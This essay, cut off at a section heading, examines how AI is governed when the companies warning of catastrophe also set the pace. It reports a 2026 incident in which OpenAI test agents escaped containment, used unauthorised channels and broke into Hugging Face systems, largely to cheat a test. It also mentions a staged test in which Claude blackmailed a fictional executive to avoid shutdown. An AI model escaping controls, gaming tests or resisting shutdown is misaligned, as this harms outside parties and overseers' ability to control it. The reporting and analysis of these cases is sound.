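# Governing a Rapid AI Transition When Those Who Warn of Its Risks Also Set Its Pace

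## The people who warn about AI while building it

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. Meanwhile, reporters were going through Anthropic's leaked prospectus, the document describing the company to investors before it first sells shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

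Lawyers fill prospectuses with everything that might go wrong, so the warning alone would not show much. (In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), the outlet's business staff had tried drafting the warning themselves nearly three weeks earlier.) But Anthropic's leaders had been giving the same warning for years outside any legal filing, and investors still bought the shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion, which made it one of the most valuable companies in the world (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*).

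A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, then, and the people who lead several of them believe that the technology could end in catastrophe. Those people also decide, more than anyone else, how fast it advances. To govern a dangerous technology a society has to know what is happening, hold back where the danger outruns the precautions, write rules, and enforce them. Each of these now depends partly on companies that gain from speed:

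- **Knowledge.** Much of the best evidence sits inside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators saw a great deal of internal data, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.
- **Restraint.** Until a law compels them, only the companies can slow their own work, and one that slows alone may simply fall behind.
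- **Rules.** Legislators hear from the companies' lobbyists while they write. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits that its public warnings would seem to favour.
- **Enforcement.** President Trump praised the September accord for its "tremendous self-policing", which is a fair description of who does the enforcing.

"Partly" matters here. Governments can still subpoena, legislate and forbid, and much turns on whether they do.

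### Some terms

A *frontier company* trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the clear cases in late 2026. Nvidia, which sells them chips, is not a frontier company by this definition. A model is the trained program. It becomes an *agent* when someone gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it work through a task on its own.

*Capabilities* are what a model can do, as distinct from how safely it does it. A company can improve capabilities while neglecting safety, and most of the dispute is about whether that is happening. *Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It does not require malice or consciousness. If training rewards a model for passing tests, the model may learn to look for any way to pass them, including ways its developers would have forbidden had they thought of them.

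*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It ranges from AI writing code that human researchers have asked for to AI systems choosing experiments, running them and building their own successors with hardly any human involvement. People worry about it because each improvement could shorten the wait for the next, which would leave less time to check each new model.

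### Two open letters in 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing the largest AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, organised the letter. The signers feared "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". They included Elon Musk, whose company xAI would sign the White House accord three years later. Roose noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that few people from the leading AI companies signed the letter.

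The company leaders signed a different statement, which the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published on May 30. It said in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, along with more than 350 other executives, researchers and engineers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the research on neural networks that modern AI grew out of. LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had not signed by the day the statement appeared.

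A sceptic will notice that the executives chose the May statement, which named a danger and left the remedy open, over the March letter, which asked their companies for a prompt pause of a stated length. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was deliberately brief because a long list of proposals would have diluted the message and split the signers. That explains the drafting but doesn't quite answer the sceptic. In the executives' favour, some of them were asking for remedies elsewhere. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that same month that the risks warranted government intervention. He also supported licences for the makers of the largest models, and he and two colleagues had proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

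In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains that he thought little of a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of those days could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but it implies that the time to slow down comes only after the companies have built something dangerous enough to be worth studying.

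In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* published extracts from a 38-page essay in which Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing around 2027 and called it a possible national security threat without precedent. He listed AI companies themselves among the risks, and described the money to be made from AI as a trap that makes restraint very hard for anyone to impose. Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was widely discussed in Silicon Valley, and AI was doing 90% of the programming behind the company's products.

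### Measuring the pace

The most common measure of how much had changed between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the model takes. A model with a one-hour time horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

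Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began by timing people. Professionals with about five years' experience on average worked through most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software. Some took only seconds: one three-second task asked which of four files was a shell script. Converting data from one format to another, with the rules to be worked out from examples, took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took eight hours. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on every task, scored the results automatically, and fitted a curve:

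p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and h is the model's time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. At 80% reliability, the same models' horizons were four to six times shorter than at 50%, so a model can have an impressive time horizon and still be a poor choice for unsupervised work.

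GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates about three and a half minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and about 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an uncertainty range of roughly three to twelve hours for the latter. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At that rate the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

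The method isn't precise enough to justify that decimal point. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed. The enlarged set included 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Models also do worse on messier tasks, where feedback is poor or the agent must find information for itself, although Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving on those tasks at a similar rate.

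The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about two and thirty minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Time horizons probably overstate progress in 2023 and 2024 more than in 2026, since difficulty rises almost regularly with human time for the longer tasks. The growth is real on any of these readings, but its exact rate is less certain.

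Part of the recent speed seems to come from AI itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), summarises METR's findings at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Because of the redactions, outsiders must take much of the reasoning on trust.

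### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, on systems meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into outside systems. These included systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had directed the attack. To a large extent, the models were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers.

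METR and the research group Redwood Research conducted a separate investigation. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI nonetheless called the episode a "warning shot" and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. Its disclosure was incomplete even then, as Forlini pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

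The loss was small, but it changed the debate. People who warned of misalignment had until then relied heavily on arguments about future systems and on staged tests, such as one in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. Now they could point to an actual break-in at another company. They could also point out that OpenAI, the company best placed to know what its agents were doing, had found out late. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. On the day of the White House accord, Basu writes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

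Amodei cited the incident and the speed-up in AI research as his two reasons for calling in September for slower growth in capabilities. He argues that the same misaligned behaviour in more capable agents could do catastrophic harm. In his opinion, a swarm of them might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The models in July had fewer safeguards than the products OpenAI sells, so the incident is better evidence about models used inside a frontier company than about those customers use. Amodei also runs OpenAI's chief rival, which is a reason for care, though he concedes in the essay that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

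### September 2026

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes warnings and releases that came within days of each other. On a Thursday in early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a "generational leap". That Sunday, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a step towards recursive self-improvement. On Tuesday, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above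 10%, but remained at the company. Also on Tuesday, OpenAI revealed that a still stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

The 2023 warnings came in a joint statement that proposed no plan of action. By 2026, senior technical staff were saying under their own names that their employers' work was moving faster than the precautions.

People draw three broad conclusions from this record. Amodei and others inside the companies argue that careful developers should stay at the frontier, where their example and commercial success can pull rivals towards safer practice. Others want the building to stop, and Mowshowitz observes that this is still possible, whether the companies choose it or someone makes them. A third group distrusts the warnings. Bores compares the companies' words with their lobbying, while others see only "marketing hype"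 before a share sale. The British politician Darren Jones acknowledged the charge of hype in a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, but urged governments to step in regardless.

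## Why people who fear the technology choose to build it

Most of the people who run the frontier companies worried about AI before they had companies. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones then, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. That is good evidence against the simplest charge of hype, that they warn about AI to raise the value of their companies, because the warnings came first. It also makes it harder to understand why they chose to build the technology.

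Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and told an interviewer the next year that AI was his number one risk for the century. Google bought the company in 2014. In a May 2015 email that became public years later during their court fight, Altman told Musk he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. When OpenAI announced its founding that December, it said there was a need for a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of putting safety first. Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed the pause letter.

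OpenAI was founded in response to Google, and Anthropic largely in response to OpenAI. The founders shared a line of reasoning that was supposed to protect the world from such companies, but it has now led to the creation of several.

### The argument for taking part

Amodei gives the fullest recent statement of this reasoning. He trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recounts that he soon saw the same technology could do great harm and had to ask himself whether to work in the field at all.

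The argument starts from the belief that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one person or company decides. Many groups have the means, the benefits are enormous, and Amodei thinks a halt is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also thinks the danger depends on developers' choices and isn't fixed in advance. How likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers add and how they test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If all that is right, it matters a great deal who builds it.

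Working at a frontier company also gives people knowledge and credibility that outsiders lack. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in late 2025 why he was leaving a large grant-making foundation to help design Claude's character. He wrote that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do alignment research on the most capable models, demonstrate alarming behaviour publicly, give governments credible evidence of how dangerous the systems are, and support the right regulations and pauses. A university group can do some of this, but it has weaker models to work with and gets less attention.

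Amodei's last step is what he calls the *race to the top*, in which a careful and successful company leads its rivals to adopt its safety practices. Rivals can use the safety techniques it publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. He describes the effect of hiring in the most detail. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that after a few such conversations those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

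He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he grants that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage that tension and has made many mistakes.

### When joining lowers the risk

A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let *q* be the risk of catastrophe if the careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a chance *s* of building powerful AI first, and in that case the risk is *c*. If someone else gets there first, the risk is *q* + *a*. The term *a* is the risk that the newcomer adds to its rivals' work by leaving them less time, minus whatever they take off by copying its safety practices. The total risk with the newcomer in the race is

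s × c + (1 − s) × (q + a)

and this is lower than *q* only if

s(q − c) > (1 − s)a

The left side is the expected gain from a careful winner, and the right side is the expected harm from having hurried the others, in the cases where one of them wins.

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Without the newcomer, the risk is 20%. The newcomer has a 30% chance of being first, and would run a risk of 12% if it were. Joining breaks even when *a*, the risk it adds to its rivals, is about 3.4 percentage points. If the newcomer adds 2 points, the total risk falls to 19%. If it adds 5 points, the total rises to 21.1%, and the world would have been safer without the company, even though it is careful and well-meaning.

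Total risk for other values, with *q* still at 20% and *c* at 12% (again illustrative):

| Chance of being first | a = −1 point | a = 0 | a = 2 points | a = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.3% | 19.2% | 21.0% | 23.7% |
| 30% | 16.9% | 17.6% | 19.0% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

When *a* is 2 points, a company with a 10% chance of winning makes things worse by joining, and a company with a 30% chance makes them better. People who accept the argument therefore have a reason to try to lead once they have joined, which partly explains how companies founded out of caution came to lead the field. But a company usually improves its chance of winning by spending more on capabilities, which raises *a*, and by working faster, which raises *c*. If haste cuts the newcomer's safety advantage from 8 points to 4, the break-even value of *a* falls from 3.4 points to 1.7.

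The left-hand column shows the race to the top in its strongest form. If rivals copy a careful company so much that *a* is negative, the company helps even if it has no chance of winning. Amodei partly endorses this case in a footnote, where he says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

The formula also favours participation by treating the outcome as settled once somebody builds powerful AI. If a careless company can still cause a catastrophe a few months after the careful one succeeds, winning is worth less than *q* − *c*. Amodei hopes that well-built AI will be among the best defences against badly built AI, and the argument for participation depends on that hope more than its supporters tend to say.

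### What is known about each term

Events have favoured the participants on the question of whether they could be first. Anthropic went from a research group to a company whose models compete for the top of the rankings. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the news reached people who had expected the company to stay behind. In the forum discussion *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3*, one commenter cited early reports from users that the model was noticeably better than GPT-4.

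Another participant in the same discussion disputed the safety advantage, arguing that if alignment is very hard, a company that tries somewhat harder is about as likely to fail as one that doesn't, particularly if staying in the lead forces it to make the same decisions as everyone else. In the formula, *c* rises to *q* and the gain disappears. Carlsmith lends this argument some support. He doesn't think any company, including the one he was about to join, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He describes the best available plan as, in effect, either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem in time.

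The strength of the participation argument probably depends on the type of risk. Filters that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon and security that stops thieves from copying it are ordinary engineering, and a company that spends more on them should get more protection. Nobody has shown that extra care makes an AI system much safer when it is far more capable than the people checking it. Readers who worry mainly about misuse should therefore find the argument more convincing than those who worry mainly about misalignment.

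The argument is most likely to depend on the remaining term, *a*. The best candidate for a copied practice is the safety policy that ties safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a comparable framework in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but the British government was pressing the leading companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so some of them might have written one anyway. A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a company. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting some, and Amodei notes that the White House accord later that month advocated similar steps across the industry. The only evidence for the hiring effect is his own testimony, and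 he is not well placed to know why a rival changed its mind.

There is better evidence that careful entrants speed up the field. Amodei's admission is stronger evidence than his claims about copying because it goes against his interest. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers meaningfully accelerated capabilities in the past, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models. He also reports some evidence that early investors came to believe Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. In his view, the company did take costly steps to hold back, so its reluctance was real, but it did not last. This is roughly what the inequality predicts for a company that grew more confident in its own *c* and wanted a larger *s*.

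Estimates of *a* usually include how much the entrant speeds up existing rivals, but omit the possibility that someone will find this careful company inadequate and start another. OpenAI's founders may have thought they were adding one competitor to Google, but they were also training the people who would found Anthropic.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, pulling rivals towards both its safety practices and superintelligence. That might be a fair trade if the practices were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate". He also stresses the concession that a company can set an example from second place. He rather likes the hiring trick, but cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a given practice mattered to them.

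This suggests that *a* is more likely to be positive than negative, though it doesn't provide a numerical estimate. If *a* is positive, participants would need both a real safety advantage and a decent chance of winning to justify taking part, because setting a good example would not be enough.

### The optimist decides

The people deciding whether to join estimate *q*, *c* and *a* themselves, and even sincere, careful people can err in a predictable direction. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that five groups could each take the same harmful action, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 67%, so the harm probably happens even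 though every group means well and is likely to judge the action correctly.

The *unilateralist's curse* is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the value most. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average one. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin, who reportedly thought a few "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two, and the country is still dealing with the consequences.

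Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that, before acting, a group suppose it is the most optimistic of all those who could act, and ask whether the action would still look good. In one version of their model, where the typical error in an estimate is one unit, a group deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two groups and to 1 with four. They also suggest sharing evidence, deferring to laws or institutions, or holding a vote among those able to act. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February had agreed on guidelines.

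The model fits AI imperfectly. The leaders of the frontier companies have worked together, read the same essays and seen much of the same evidence, so their errors are surely correlated. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the 67% would drop back to 20%, and the leaders' agreement with one another would be little evidence that they were right. The model also assumes that the value of the action doesn't depend on who takes it, which Amodei denies. It therefore applies less clearly to a fifth company joining a race among four others than to the decision to start the race, or to be the first to cross some new line, for instance by leaving an AI system to build its successor without human involvement.

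A more general objection, which Bostrom and colleagues concede, is that the historical record doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong, and much scientific progress came from people whose contemporaries would have stopped them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures. One might add that a society can recover from a bad leak more easily than from the catastrophe the AI companies describe.

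Selection makes the unilateralist's curse worse. People who concluded that the technology was too dangerous to build mostly didn't start AI companies, and some who reached that conclusion later have left, as Jacob Coxon did in September. Each such departure slightly raises the average optimism of the group that remains. Bostrom and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in their own remedy, a vote among those able to act, which excludes everyone who gave up that ability because they thought the act was wrong.

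Company leaders' fears about AI look fairly ordinary compared with those of researchers. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. The leaders are more likely to differ in their confidence that they in particular can manage the danger, which in the formula is a belief about *q* − *c*.

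Money and like-minded colleagues also influence people who have already joined an AI company. Carlsmith worried about both before he joined Anthropic. A company can be an echo chamber, and a salary or shares give an employee a reason not to reach conclusions that would hurt the business. He planned to keep in touch with people who held other views, and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see his Anthropic shares lose value. Someone replying to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take the shares at all, given that his evaluation might suggest that further training or deployment was unsafe. The question is fair, because he would still have money at stake even if he could afford to lose it. Probably few of his colleagues wrote publicly about the problem before starting work.

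### The case for refusing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the longest-standing writers on AI risk, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will lose control of it, whatever their intentions. If they are right, *q* and *c* are both close to 100% once someone builds it, so the careful company has no advantage over others and its participation only speeds up development. The argument for participation then fails even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

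Others reach the same practical conclusion on moral grounds. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wants to stop the car, while Amodei wants to slow it. Häggström rejects making restraint depend on what rivals do, as Amodei does in his proposal for longer waiting periods between generations of models. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or prevent it.

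Alexander named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to argue against it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, worried companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue, and worried employees should quit even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors. Alexander would prefer a pause that everyone joins, but he thinks it probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in a fallback he calls Plan C. In Plan C, the companies most concerned about alignment build up a lead, pause among themselves when the systems are about to become very dangerous, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Plan C would fail if SURA's supporters persuaded those companies to close.

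Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is essentially the same plan as that of people who openly want their own side to dominate. In his view, both groups argue that AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore get there first. Every participant can make this argument. In the inequality, each company enters 12% for itself and 20% for its rivals. Two companies can't each be safer than the other, so at least one is racing on a mistaken estimate, and there is no obvious way to find out which.

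Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer. His first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that the companies might not manage even that. This answers the suggestion that he wants domination, but it does little to address the problem of the mistaken estimate, because Plan C requires the leading company to recognise the dangerous moment and then stop while its competitors are catching up.

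Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause may never come and that the world should prepare for that. But that is a judgement about the world's combined efforts, and it doesn't follow that any particular engineer should stay. Mowshowitz expects that reasonable forms of quitting and speaking out would probably help even Plan C, though he admits that the direction of the effect is unclear.

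The choice may also be less stark than either side suggests. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. The company would give up much less than by closing, and the pause would test the belief that rivals will never stop. As Irving acknowledges, though, the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was having any effect, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

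Carlsmith's reply to the case for refusal is the most interesting from an insider because he concedes so much of that case. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He writes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He doesn't think medical and economic benefits justify the attempt. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway.

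He joined nonetheless. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm and that the present situation would be worse without it, though he notes that a fair comparison would have to include what its staff might otherwise be doing. He also considers the objection that a company should act as it would want all the others to act, and so refuse to race. He thinks this fails because some competitors say they will race regardless, and a good example won't change their minds.

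One reader complained that the whole piece read like a case for not taking the job. That is unfair to the reasoning, but it does identify the premise the decision depends on, which is that others will build the technology anyway. By Carlsmith's own account, nothing else is strong enough to justify the work without that premise.

### The Manhattan Project

Physicists have faced a similar situation. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, feared that Germany would use nuclear fission to make a bomb. Hoping to prevent a catastrophe, he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. The letter helped to start the American programme that built the bomb, which grew to employ more than 130,000 people.

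Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, independently reasoned the same way. In 1939 he saw that fission might allow an explosion of unprecedented power. In a later account quoted by The Independent, he said he first tried to put it out of his mind: "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice". Bostrom and colleagues write that he resolved to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because the Germans were likely to be working on a bomb. He later joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the weapon. In an interview in the National Security Archive, he recalled that he and others had thought they needed the bomb to prevent its use.

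Germany had decided against a large-scale bomb project. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found evidence of this, according to The New York Review of Books. That removed the reason many of the scientists had come to Los Alamos. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* takes this as a warning for AI, since some of the best minds of a generation had raced against an opponent who was not racing.

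Rotblat left the project on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed. His own Rotblat Account considers why the others stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity. They wanted to know whether the calculations would prove correct and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the test took place in July, and the United States bombed two Japanese cities in August.

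The people in charge had never shared the scientists' condition. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos made him promise not to discuss his reasons. They agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure couldn't prompt his colleagues to reconsider.

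The comparison has limits. The physicists couldn't see what the Germans were doing, whereas anyone can try a rival's latest AI model on the day of its release, so the competition between today's companies is clearly real. But nobody knows what the others would do if the leader stopped. Companies now justify their work by the belief that rivals would continue, as the physicists in 1942 justified theirs by the belief that Germany was building a bomb. The companies have even less direct evidence for their belief, because no leader has yet stopped. An engineer who leaves an AI company can also say why, within the limits of confidentiality, which Rotblat could not do.

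The comparison with Los Alamos applies best to the behaviour of people who join for a conditional reason. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, it would stop. Carlsmith thinks that the company may one day need to drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would, given the commercial pressure to continue. At Los Alamos, scientists with strong consciences and no financial stake could see that their reason for joining no longer held, and one of them, Rotblat, left. Forty years later he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

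## Who inside a company can slow it down

If Amodei ever decided that Anthropic had to stop, he would need a board that didn't fire him, money to keep paying for computers that brought in less revenue, and staff willing to stay. A board that wants to overrule the head of a company also needs the support of staff and investors. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pushed for his return.

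### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019, when it needed more money than donors would give, it set up a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors. The nonprofit's board kept control. Its directors owed their duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on the board.

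On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By the following Wednesday OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

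The directors had the legal right to do what they did. They lost because Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, and if the staff had left, the board would have been in charge of a company with few employees.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can slow a company down, because the directors weren't trying to. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Safety did play some part, since Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. A board that halted a training run and explained why might keep more of the staff's support. But it would be asking them to accept less valuable shares, and a rival could still offer them jobs.

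### What the nonprofit kept

Investors disliked the old structure, and OpenAI needed their money. In December 2024 it proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a revised version in October. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The reorganisation also removed the caps on investors' returns.

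The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained two conditions that matter more for safety. The directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a Foundation committee can halt the release of a model.

Formally, this is a stronger check than most companies have. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. A power over releases may also come too late, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. And a committee can't act on a danger that the company's leaders haven't recognised.

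### Anthropic's founders and its trust

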